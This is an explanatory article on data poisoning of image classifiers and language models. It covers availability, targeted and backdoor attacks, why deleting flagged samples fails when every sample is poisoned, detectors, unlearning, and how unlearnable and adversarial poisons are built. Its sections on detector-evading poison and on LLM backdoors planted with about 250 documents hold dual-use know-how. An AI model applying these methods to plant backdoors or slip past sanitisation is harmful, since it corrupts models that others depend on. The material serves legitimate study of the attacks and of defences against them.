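# Poisoning a whole training set versus poisoning a few samples, and why removing flagged samples does not undo an availability attack

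## What does it mean to poison a training set?

Data poisoning means changing the data a machine-learning model learns from to make the model behave as the poisoner wants. The poisoner doesn't have to alter the model itself. Some poisoners alter a handful of training samples to plant one specific error. Others alter every sample, usually by too little for anyone to see, and the resulting model is useless on ordinary inputs. The obvious remedy is to find the suspicious samples and delete them, and how well that works depends a great deal on how many samples the poisoner changed. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), notes that most of the research concerns models that classify images. Images also make the ideas easiest to follow.

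### Training and testing

A training set is a collection of examples with known answers. CIFAR-10, which many poisoning experiments use, has 50,000 small colour training photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and assigns a probability to each of the ten labels. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, millions of adjustable numbers that start out random.

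The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a picture of a frog, the loss is about 0.1 if the model put 90% on "frog", and about 2.3 if it put only 10% there, as random guessing would. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of images and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, making many passes through the set. If some feature of the training images predicts their labels, these steps will tend to make use of it, whether or not the feature is a sensible one.

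A low loss on the training images therefore proves little. CIFAR-10 also has a test set of 10,000 images that are not used in training. Clean test accuracy is the share of these unaltered images that the trained model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 10%, since there are ten classes. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, reached 94.56% after ordinary training.

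### Changes too small to see

A computer stores a colour photograph as three whole numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 numbers. Poisoners who want their changes to go unnoticed keep to a perturbation budget, a cap on how far any of these numbers may move. The usual cap is 8 steps up or down, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers write this cap as 8/255, about 3% of the full range, because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) took the figure from earlier studies, which reported that people cannot see changes of this size. The cap applies to each number separately, so all 3,072 may move at once, each in its own direction, which allows a huge variety of patterns.

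Those earlier studies dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered within such a budget to make an already trained model misclassify them. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker making an adversarial example instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, trimming any change that exceeds the budget. A person still sees a hen, but the model now classifies the image as an ostrich. This attack changes only the input and leaves the model as it was. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that poisoning, by contrast, happens before or during training and changes the model itself.

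Fowl and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 by turning every training image into an adversarial example within the 8/255 budget, while keeping all the correct labels. A fresh ResNet-18 trained on these images reached only 6.25% accuracy on clean test images, which is worse than guessing. With random noise under the same budget, accuracy stayed at 90.52%. The damage therefore comes from the pattern of the changes, and their size alone explains very little of it.

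### Who poisons, and to what end

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by goal. In a targeted attack, the poisoner picks one or a few test inputs in advance and tries to make the model get only those wrong. In a backdoor attack, a trigger in the input causes the misbehaviour. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists BadNets as the first backdoor attack. In BadNets, the poisoner pastes a small patch onto some of the training images and changes their labels to a class they choose. The trained model then assigns any image with the patch to that class and classifies other images normally.

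An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy across normal inputs, without a chosen input or a trigger. The name comes from computer security, where a system loses availability when legitimate users can no longer get proper service from it. Targeted and backdoor attacks count as integrity violations, because the system works as usual except for the errors the poisoner planted.

Some attackers poison training data to sabotage a model. NIST describes campaigns in which senders aimed millions of emails at Google's Gmail spam filter to corrupt what it learned, so that other malicious mail could get through later. Much of the work on availability attacks, however, is about people who want to protect their own data from companies that collect photographs from the internet and train commercial models on them without asking. Huang and colleagues proposed "unlearnable examples" as a countermeasure.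 The owner adds an invisible perturbation to a picture before uploading it. The picture still works as a profile photo, but a model trained on such pictures learns little that carries over to clean ones. In their tests on CIFAR-10, this lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.77% to 19.93%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media company could also perturb all its users' images before displaying them, which would protect the users' privacy and preserve the company's advantage over competitors who scrape its site.

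Writers name the parties differently depending on whom they sympathize with. Huang and colleagues call the person who adds the perturbation the "defender". Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, call the same person the data owner and the attacker, and they call the company that trains on the data without permission the exploiter and the victim. "Poisoner" and "victim", the terms Fowl and colleagues use, work for both sabotage and data protection if "victim" means anyone who trains on the altered data, with or without a right to it. "Defence" is ambiguous too, because a method that makes poisoned images usable again helps both a hospital whose records somebody has sabotaged and a firm that wants to train on photographs whose owners tried to prevent it.

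### How much of the data

Poisoning attacks differ in their goal and in their poison ratio, which is the share of training samples that are poisoned. In principle any goal could go with any ratio, but in practice the two are linked closely enough that they are easy to confuse. Yu and Sakuma compare the main types of attack and put the ratio at under 10% for backdoor and targeted attacks, but at 100% for the established availability attacks with imperceptible changes.

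A poisoner can plant an error with only a few samples that pull the model towards it. The remaining clean samples don't get in the way, and they help hide the attack by keeping the model working well enough that nobody looks closer. A poisoner who wants the model to fail at everything has to overcome the influence of every clean sample. This has proved very difficult to do with changes that nobody can see, as long as a fair number of clean samples remain.

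There are exceptions, though, and they show that goal and scope really are separate:

| Goal | A few samples (under about 10%) | A substantial part | Every sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Feature collision, gradient matching | StingRay | – |
| Backdoor | Patch triggers such as BadNets | – | – |
| Availability | One mislabelled digit added to 100 samples; 3% extra images added to CIFAR-10 | Label flipping; parameter matching | Unlearnable examples; adversarial examples used as training data |

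A dash means that Yu and Sakuma's comparison includes no standard attack of that kind. The targeted attacks on the left use a small number of correctly labelled images. According to *SAGE* (2026), a work on cleaning poisoned data, feature collision moves the poisoned images close to the chosen test image in the model's internal representation. Gradient matching shapes the poisoned images so that their gradients push the parameters in the direction the poisoner wants. StingRay also causes errors only on chosen inputs, but according to NIST the poisoner needs control over a large fraction of the training set. Label flipping gives training samples wrong labels, and it may also require a large share of the data to reduce general accuracy. Yu and Sakuma devised parameter matching to try to make imperceptible availability attacks work on part of a dataset. It needs at least 40% of the samples and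 a perturbation budget of 25/255, about three times the usual one.

An outsider who controls only a small share of a large training set can still control many samples. *SAGE* notes that someone who bought expired web domains could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M. That is about 40,000 of 400 million images, which is far more than a typical targeted attack requires but far less than the whole set.

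### Two senses of "availability attack"

The mislabelled digit in the table comes from *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, and its position is determined by the training points close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The researchers trained one on 100 images of handwritten digits, for example sevens against ones. They then took a seven, labelled it "1", and altered its pixels step by step to raise the error on a separate set of digits. The lower stroke of the seven straightened until it resembled a one. Adding this one image to the training set raised the classification error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20% in the runs they present. Anyone checking the hundred images by eye would probably have noticed it.

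Biggio and colleagues do not mention availability, but later writers, including Fowl and colleagues, cite their work as an early availability attack. For some years the term roughly meant using a small share of conspicuous samples to reduce a simple model's accuracy. Deep neural networks are much harder to degrade this way. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added poisoned images equal to 3% of the CIFAR-10 training data and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%, which took 162 hours of computing on eight graphics processors. Adding the same share of images with flipped labels left accuracy at 94.79%. They also tried the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues on larger sets of digits, with the poison ratio fixed at 3%, and found that it weakened as the training set grew. The large effect in the 2012 paper is therefore partly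 due to its training set of only 100 images.

Researchers who wanted to disable a deep network outright began perturbing all of its training data. Fowl and colleagues note that early availability attacks often modified a small portion of the data, while recent ones modify all the data that the victim uses. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the two kinds of attack. In the older kind, poisoned samples make up a fraction of the dataset, can differ from natural ones by any amount, and are fairly easy to tell apart from them. Unlearnable examples fill the entire training set, stay within a perturbation bound such as 8/255, and have correct labels. An attacker who injects samples into a clean dataset cannot poison the whole set by adding more. As Lu and colleagues point out, the clean samples are still there, so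 the poisoned share never reaches 100%.

Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues treat "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" as synonyms, while Yu and Sakuma use "indiscriminate" for the older kind of attack and "availability" for the imperceptible kind. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives label flipping as its example of an attack that lowers overall accuracy, whereas *When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes perturbing the entire training set as the standard setting for unlearnable examples. It is safest to define an availability attack by its goal alone, as the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) does, and to state the poison ratio separately. An attack that changes every sample is then a whole-dataset attack, whatever its goal.

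This distinction matters because it affects the advice people get about removal. NIST's taxonomy groups poisoned spam filters, flipped labels and noise that a generative model adds to correctly labelled images under one heading, availability poisoning. The first mitigation it lists there is sanitisation, which means deleting the poisoned samples before training, on the grounds that they typically differ from regular ones. This works for the mislabelled digit, because removing that one image leaves the 100 clean ones. In a whole-dataset attack, there are no regular samples to compare against. A detector that flags a tenth of a fully perturbed CIFAR-10 leaves 45,000 images, all of them perturbed. NIST adds that availability attacks are usually easy to detect because the model's accuracy drops so far. That is also true of whole-dataset attacks if the victim has some clean images to test on,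 but detecting the attack does not give the victim a clean training set.

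## Why does removing samples work when only a few are poisoned?

The hard part of removing a mislabelled digit from a large training set is finding it. Detectors assume that harmful samples look different from clean ones. A sample that closely resembles the clean ones pulls the model in the same direction as they do, so it changes little. A poisoner with only a few samples needs each of them to have a large effect, which should make them look different from the clean majority. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) sets out this reasoning and then shows how a careful poisoner can get around it.

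Most detectors score each training sample by how unusual it is within its class, delete the samples with the highest scores, and keep the rest for training. They differ in how they define "unusual".

### Distance and loss

The simplest detectors measure how far a sample lies from the centre of its class, which is the average of all samples with that label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two versions for problems with two classes. In both, μ is the centre of the sample's own class and ν is the centre of the other. The sphere defence keeps a sample x only if ‖x − μ‖ ≤ r, so x must lie within a radius r of μ. The slab defence keeps x only if |(x − μ) · (μ − ν)| ≤ s, where s is a threshold. This limits how far x can be from μ along the direction of the line joining the two centres and ignores all other directions.

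Suppose the sevens have their centre at (0, 0) and the ones at (10, 0). A sample labelled "7" at (8, 0) is 8 units from its own centre, so a sphere of radius 10 doesn't exclude it. Its slab score is high, at 8 × 10 = 80, because it is displaced from the sevens' centre towards the ones. A sample labelled "7" at (0, 9) is further from the centre but has a slab score of zero, because its displacement is at right angles to the line between the two centres.

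Both defences need the centres of the clean classes, and a defender who has only the poisoned data must estimate them from that data. Steinhardt and colleagues tested the effect of this on 13,007 images of ones and sevens. With the true centres, the classifier's error never exceeded 4% under the attacks they tried, even when the attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data. With estimated centres, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%. The poisoned points shifted the estimated centres towards themselves, which rotated the slab and let through points far outside the original region. When the attacker could add at most 5%, the images stayed safe even with estimated centres. A detector of this kind therefore depends on a low poison ratio for a usable estimate of normal data.

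A third detector uses the loss. The defender trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and deletes the samples with the highest loss. If the model gives a seven mislabelled as a "1" only a 1% probability of being a "1", the loss on that sample is about 4.6, far higher than for a sample whose label gets a high probability. A large network can memorize the wrong label, though, and then the loss no longer identifies the sample.

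### Spectral signatures

Distance from the average image is a poor way to detect backdoors in photographs. Birds, for example, vary so much in colour, pose and background that one odd pixel hardly moves a picture away from the average bird. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) confirmed that their detector fails on raw pixels, but they found the poison in the network's internal features, which are lists of numbers the network computes from an image before its final answer. Training amplifies the features that respond to a trigger because the trigger predicts the poisoner's chosen label very reliably.

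Their method starts by training a network on the full, poisoned set. For each class, the defender records the internal features of every image, subtracts the class average, and finds the direction in which these vectors vary most (the top singular vector). An image's score is the square of its vector's component along that direction. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images they expect, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. Because the defender doesn't know which class the poisoner chose, they have to do this in every class, so clean classes lose some images too.

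Suppose the class "bird" contains 5,000 birds and 500 planes that carry a trigger and the wrong label. If the network's features separate the two groups widely enough, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from one group to the other. The class average lies one eleventh of the way from the birds to the planes. Ignoring the spread within each group, a plane is ten times as far from the average as a bird, and its squared score is a hundred times as high.

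Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this method is sure to work. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The method separates the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart for ε = 10% and about 24σ apart for ε = 1%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method can succeed when the condition fails, but a very small group of poisoned samples contributes so little to the overall variation that the top direction may not point at it. Having few poisoned samples helps because plenty of clean data remains after the defender deletes the suspects, not because the poisoned samples are easier to find.

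In the experiments, the poisoner added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to one class of CIFAR-10, about 0.5% or 1% of the training set. In one run with 500 poisoned images and "bird" as the target, the network classified 89.8% of marked test images as birds. The detector removed all but seven of the 500, and the retrained network misclassified 1.5% of marked images as birds, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poison. Accuracy on normal images stayed between 92% and 93% throughout. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the same detection method for models that process program code, and reports that poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a backdoor to succeed every time.

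### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 50,000 samples, as CIFAR-10 does, and 500 of them are poisoned. A detector catches 90% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Clean | Poisoned | Total | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 49,500 | 500 | 50,000 | 1% |
| Deleted | 2,475 | 450 | 2,925 | 15% |
| Left for training | 47,025 | 50 | 47,075 | 0.1% |

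About 85% of the deleted samples were clean, but losing them does little harm because 47,025 clean samples remain. The deletion reduces the poison ratio by a factor of almost ten.

Whether the last 50 matter depends on the attack. They would hardly affect general accuracy, given that Lu and colleagues needed 3% poison to lower it by five or six points. Backdoors are less predictable. In one of the runs by Tran and colleagues, the detector missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, and the trigger worked on the retrained network only 2% of the time. But *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, deleting 80% of the manipulated samples and retraining did not remove the effect. In a set of 50,000, that would leave 100 manipulated samples.

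The assumed false alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with a trigger spread faintly across the whole image, and changed their labels. Spectral signatures caught 88.3% of the poison, almost the same as in the example, but only 1.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, which implies that the detector flagged about 34,000 images, two thirds of the training set. The same calculation gives about 12,000 for an ordinary patch trigger. Removal on that scale discards much of the clean data, even when only 1% of the training set is poisoned.

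### Poison that looks normal

The attacks so far were not designed to avoid detection. Koh and colleagues tested five detectors against an attacker who knows that the defender will use one. These were the sphere and slab defences, one based on the loss, one that flags samples outside the main directions of variation in the data, and one that flags samples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. One dataset was the Enron collection of 4,137 emails, which the model had to sort into spam and legitimate mail. The attacker could add poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails for Enron. The defender deleted 5% of each class, so a perfect detector could have removed nearly all the poison.

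Older attacks failed against these detectors. The new attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. Each detector ran separately, and the attacker did not need to know which one the defender would choose.

An attacker can evade a nearest-neighbour detector by placing the poisoned samples close together. The detector flags samples that are far from their neighbours, but near-identical outliers are close to one another. The model is also more likely to fit a cluster than a lone outlier, which lowers the loss on all the cluster's members. Concentrating the poison in this way limits the attacker surprisingly little. Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class support vector machine, under mild conditions on the detector, copies of just two distinct samples can achieve anything that a more varied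 set could.

In their fastest attack, the attacker also chooses in advance the bad model they want the defender to train. They look for parameters that do badly on test data but fit the clean training data fairly well. They then compute poisoned samples whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at exactly these parameters, so that training stays there. Because the bad model fits the poisoned samples well, the loss detector doesn't flag them, and the attacker can add the limits of the sphere and slab defences as constraints. On Enron, this attack reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while an older type of attack, even with their improvements, took 286 minutes to do the same.

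These results concern linear classifiers, and the attacker had advantages that a real one might lack, including a copy of the clean training data. In the main experiments, the attacker also knew the test set. This helped but was not essential, since one of the attacks on Enron still reached 19% error without it, compared with 24% with it. The damage also depends on the type of data. Steinhardt and colleagues had already raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, against a defender who knew the true class centres. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker has much more room than with images of ones and sevens to vary an example without moving it suspiciously far from the average.

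Spectral signatures have a similar weakness. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that carry plausible labels and do not show the trigger. The experimenters mixed 100 of them with 800 clean images of the target class, ran the detector on that class only, and let it flag more than 100 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for one pair. The internal features of the poisoned and clean images overlapped too much for the detector to separate them reliably.

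Removal depends on detecting the poisoned samples. They must affect training differently from clean ones to do harm, but a particular detector may still not find any of them unusual.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

The poison ratio, used so far to measure how much poison is present, can be misleading for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the usual recommendation, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random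 tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor attack rather than an availability attack because it depends on a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Later training stages showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, they needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

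The number of poisoned samples that a filter misses can matter more than their share of the remaining data. In the worked example, 0.1% was 50 images, but in a collection of a billion documents it would be a million documents. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and a filter removed 90% of them, 250 would remain.

Souly and colleagues did not test filters. Documents that turn into random tokens would probably be easy to catch, but poisoned documents written in fluent text might not be. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

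### Removing poison from a trained model

Defenders often discover poison only after they have trained the model. If they know every poisoned sample, they can remove the poison's influence by deleting those samples and retraining from scratch, but this is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead, and most practical ones only approximate the result of retraining.

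Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods using a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. In one test, 750 poisoned images (1.5% of CIFAR-10) had lowered a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 81.67%. Retraining without them gave 89.24%. The best approximate method, which continued training the poisoned model on the remaining clean images, brought accuracy to 87.71%, about four fifths of the way back. Resetting the last few layers and training only those gave 49.90%. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the poisoned samples to raise their loss, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

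The paper's title is a little harsh for this test, but it fits the targeted attacks better. With 1.5% of the images poisoned by gradient matching, continued training kept general accuracy high but typically left the planted error in place. Gradient ascent reduced such errors in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, an older language model that the researchers had trained to judge film reviews. No method performed nearly as well as retraining across all the attacks and both kinds of data.

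Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. Poisoned samples move the parameters further than the same number of randomly chosen clean samples would, so undoing their effect takes more steps than a small amount of compute allows. The poisoned samples also push the parameters in a direction in which the gradient from the clean data is almost zero. Further training on clean data then does little to move the parameters back, because the model already does well on that data with the backdoor in place.

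Incomplete unlearning can be hard to notice. A common check is whether the model still has a suspiciously low loss on the deleted samples, and most of the eight methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter test. They added random noise to 1.5% of the training samples and recorded the noise. It did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, but after unlearning, the model's gradients still correlated with the recorded noise, which would not happen if unlearning had fully removed the samples' influence.

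A model is harder to repair when more of its data is poisoned, even if the defender knows every poisoned sample. *MUBox* (2025) reports that one unlearning method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of flipped labels in CIFAR-10 rose from 2,500 (5% of the set) to 5,000 (10%). In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), none of the methods could adequately repair an image classifier after 10,000 labels were flipped.

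### When the defender knows only some of the poison

Defenders rarely have a complete list of poisoned samples. More often, they notice one strange error, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, and have to trace it to the training samples that caused it. Li and colleagues designed Delta-Influence for this situation. It builds on influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each training sample contributed to a particular prediction. Used directly, these estimates flagged too many clean samples or missed too many poisoned ones. Delta-Influence therefore recomputes them after blurring, rotating or recolouring the misclassified test image and giving it a random label. These changes break the link between the image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned samples drops nearly every time, while the influence of clean samples shows no consistent pattern. The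 method flags samples whose influence drops under almost all the changes.

Li and colleagues tested Delta-Influence on three attacks and two image datasets, with poison ratios between 0.25% and 1%. After they deleted the flagged samples and retrained, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six combinations of attack and dataset. The next best detectors achieved this in three. For the faint trigger that had defeated spectral signatures, Delta-Influence flagged about 3,800 CIFAR-10 images, including all 500 poisoned ones. These numbers are close to those in the worked example.

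Against gradient matching, it found only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned images, yet deleting those cut the attack's success from 100% to zero. Deleting the other 80.6% instead had no effect, so most of the poisoned images contributed nothing to the attack. The share of poison that a detector catches can therefore be a poor measure of how well removal will work. With the faint trigger, by contrast, nearly every poisoned image had to be removed.

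If the missed samples do matter, retraining from scratch teaches the new model the backdoor again. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) measured this in *Potion*, with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the training images poisoned and a defender who had identified anywhere from one to all of the poisoned samples. On average, retraining restored the correct answer for only 40.68% of the test images with a trigger. An existing method called selective synaptic dampening restored it for 83.41%, and their improved version for 93.72%. The improved version also reduced the average loss of accuracy on normal images from 5.68% to 1.41%.

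Dampening avoids the drawback because it requires no further training. It estimates each parameter's importance for the known poisoned samples and for the training set as a whole. If a parameter's importance for the poisoned samples is greater by more than a chosen factor, the method shrinks it towards zero, shrinking it more when the imbalance is greater. Schoepf and colleagues made the estimates less prone to extreme values, which had led the older method to shrink parameters that the model needed. The undiscovered poison remains in the training set during this comparison, but at 2% or less it barely affects the average.

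## How are attacks on a whole dataset built?

A poisoner who can change every training image still has to decide what to change. Fowl and colleagues write this decision as a problem with two levels. Call the training images xᵢ, their labels yᵢ and the perturbations δᵢ. F(x; θ) is the output of a network with parameters θ for an image x, and L is the loss. The poisoner has to

- choose the perturbations δ that maximise the average of L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) over clean data,
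- where θ(δ) are the parameters that minimise Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ),
- and no colour value in any δᵢ exceeds the budget ε, usually 8/255.

The second line is the victim's training, which looks for the parameters that best fit the perturbed images and their correct labels. The first line is the poisoner's goal of making those parameters do badly on ordinary images. The sum in the second line assumes that the training set contains no clean images, an assumption that Yu and Sakuma drop in parameter matching.

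### Why the problem is too hard to solve directly

For a simple model such as a support vector machine, the poisoner can solve the second line exactly and calculate how the solution shifts when a pixel changes. A neural network has no such formula, so the poisoner can only find θ(δ) by training, which takes many steps. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, trained their victim networks for 100 passes through the data in batches of 128 images. On CIFAR-10 that is about 39,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before.

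To improve the perturbations, the poisoner needs to know how the final loss on clean images depends on each perturbed pixel value, and CIFAR-10 has 153.6 million of those. They would have to trace the effect of every value through all 39,000 training steps. This would give them one small adjustment to the perturbations, and they would then have to repeat the calculation because the adjustment changes how the victim's model trains. They also don't know the victim's network or its random initial parameters, so they have to use a surrogate model of their own.

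Early attacks solved the two-level optimization problem only approximately. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the victim's full training with a few steps, but reported that their attack did not work against deep networks. DeepConfuse, from 2019, uses a second network to produce the perturbations. It alternates between training a surrogate model on perturbed images for a few steps and adjusting the second network so that the surrogate does worse on clean images. Fowl and colleagues report that this takes five to seven days on a graphics processor even for simple datasets, and that a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data still reached 31.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 53.67% for an attack adapted from gradient matching.

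Neural tangent generalization attacks use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks behave during training, instead of training a surrogate step by step. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, measured 33.29% accuracy after this attack. The attacks that lowered accuracy further were built by solving an easier problem than the two-level one.

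### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues replaced the poisoner's goal with its apparent opposite. Instead of raising the loss on clean images, they look for perturbations that lower the loss on the training images:

minimise over θ and over δ: the average of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Both levels now minimize the same loss, which makes the problem much easier. The reasoning behind the attack is that a network learns from its errors. An image whose loss is already close to zero produces almost no gradient, so the network should learn nothing from it.

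The procedure starts with an untrained ResNet-18 as the surrogate and repeats three stages:

1. Train the surrogate for 10 steps on perturbed images.
2. Go through the whole training set and adjust the perturbation of each image in 20 small steps, with the surrogate's parameters held still.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed images, and stop once it is below 1%.

In stage 2, each small step follows the rule

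x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(g)),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and α is a tenth of the budget, or 0.8 colour steps. Suppose a red value starts at 120 and the loss would rise if it increased. The rule then lowers it by 0.8. After ten steps in the same direction the value is at 112, and the clip keeps it from going any further. This method is known as projected gradient descent, and most of the attacks in this section use some form of it.

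Huang and colleagues note that the surrogate must train only briefly between rounds. With more training, it would presumably learn to recognise the pictures themselves, and the perturbations could then lower its loss only slightly further.

The noise comes in two forms. Sample-wise noise gives every image its own perturbation, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 of them. This form produced the 19.93% accuracy reported earlier for a ResNet-18. The victim doesn't have to use the same network as the poisoner. Noise computed with ResNet-18 also reduced accuracy to 18.89% for a ResNet-50, 20.25% for a DenseNet-121, and 29.00% for VGG-11, an older design.

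Class-wise noise uses one perturbation for all the images with the same label, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten. The poisoner computes it in the same way, but accumulates the adjustments from all the images in a class into one shared pattern. This form lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 16.42%. Huang and colleagues computed it from a fifth of the training images, using about 10% of the computation needed to train a model normally, compared with 60% for the sample-wise form. The pattern doesn't have to cover the whole image. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, placed at a random position, lowered accuracy to 19.19%, although a patch of 8 by 8 left it at 87.23%.

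Class-wise noise is easy to remove because every image in a class carries the same perturbation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that anyone can recover the perturbation by averaging all the images in the class, and then subtract it. Anyone with a single leaked original can also recover it by subtracting that original from its published version.

Class-wise error-minimising noise can be made without the entire training set. Fowl and colleagues object that error-minimising noise requires the whole set at once, which a company that receives pictures day by day doesn't have. But Huang and colleagues also computed patterns on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and transferred them to CIFAR-10 by matching similar classes, such as hummingbird to bird and zebra to horse. Three different networks trained on the result reached about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing.

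### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl and colleagues went the other way and maximised the loss on the training images. They first train a surrogate on clean data, then freeze its parameters at θ* and solve

maximise over δ: Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ).

This is an ordinary adversarial attack on a trained model, applied to the training set. The update rule is the one above with a plus sign instead of a minus, and it runs for 250 steps per image. Since the surrogate no longer changes, each image's perturbation doesn't depend on the other images. A company that already has enough clean data to train a good surrogate could therefore process each photograph as it comes in.

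In a second version, the poisoner uses a fixed rule to assign each class a different target class, then alters the pictures to minimise the surrogate's loss for that wrong label. The published labels do not change. For CIFAR-10, the rule moves each label three places down the list, so cat pictures gain features that the surrogate associates with frogs, and frog pictures gain features of trucks.

On CIFAR-10, the first version gave the 6.25% reported earlier, and the class-targeted version came close to it with 7.25%. The difference between them shows at half the budget, 4/255, where the class-targeted version left 23.79% and the other 40.14%. On the full ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, it is much larger:

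| Training data | Budget | Accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 66.56% |
| Untargeted | 8/255 | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted | 4/255 | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted | 8/255 | 1.45% |

Fowl and colleagues suspect that an attack without assigned targets pushes most images towards a small number of classes. If many classes receive the same foreign features, those features don't help a network tell the classes apart, and it ignores them. They add in an appendix that the untargeted attack is unstable, with some runs producing much weaker poison than others, and that their tables report one of the better runs. Reporting a better run is fair, because a poisoner who owns the clean data can test several versions and publish the best, but a typical run would not achieve 6.25%.

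The attack works with surrogates of several designs. With surrogates of four other designs, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim ended up between 9.71% and 18.53%. But a surrogate given adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small perturbations, produced almost harmless poison and left the victim's accuracy at 81.79%.

The same approach works outside classification. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models and removing it afterwards, lists several methods that maximise the loss of an image generator. For example, Anti-DreamBooth perturbs a person's photographs so that others cannot train a generator on them to produce new pictures of that person.

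### Why adversarial noise had seemed useless

Before Fowl and colleagues published their attack, Huang and colleagues had tried noise of this kind and rejected it. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image to maximise the loss of a trained ResNet-18, within the same budget of 8/255, and found that networks trained on these images still did well on clean ones. They thought this was because images with a high loss influence training more than images with a low loss, so they chose to minimise the loss instead.

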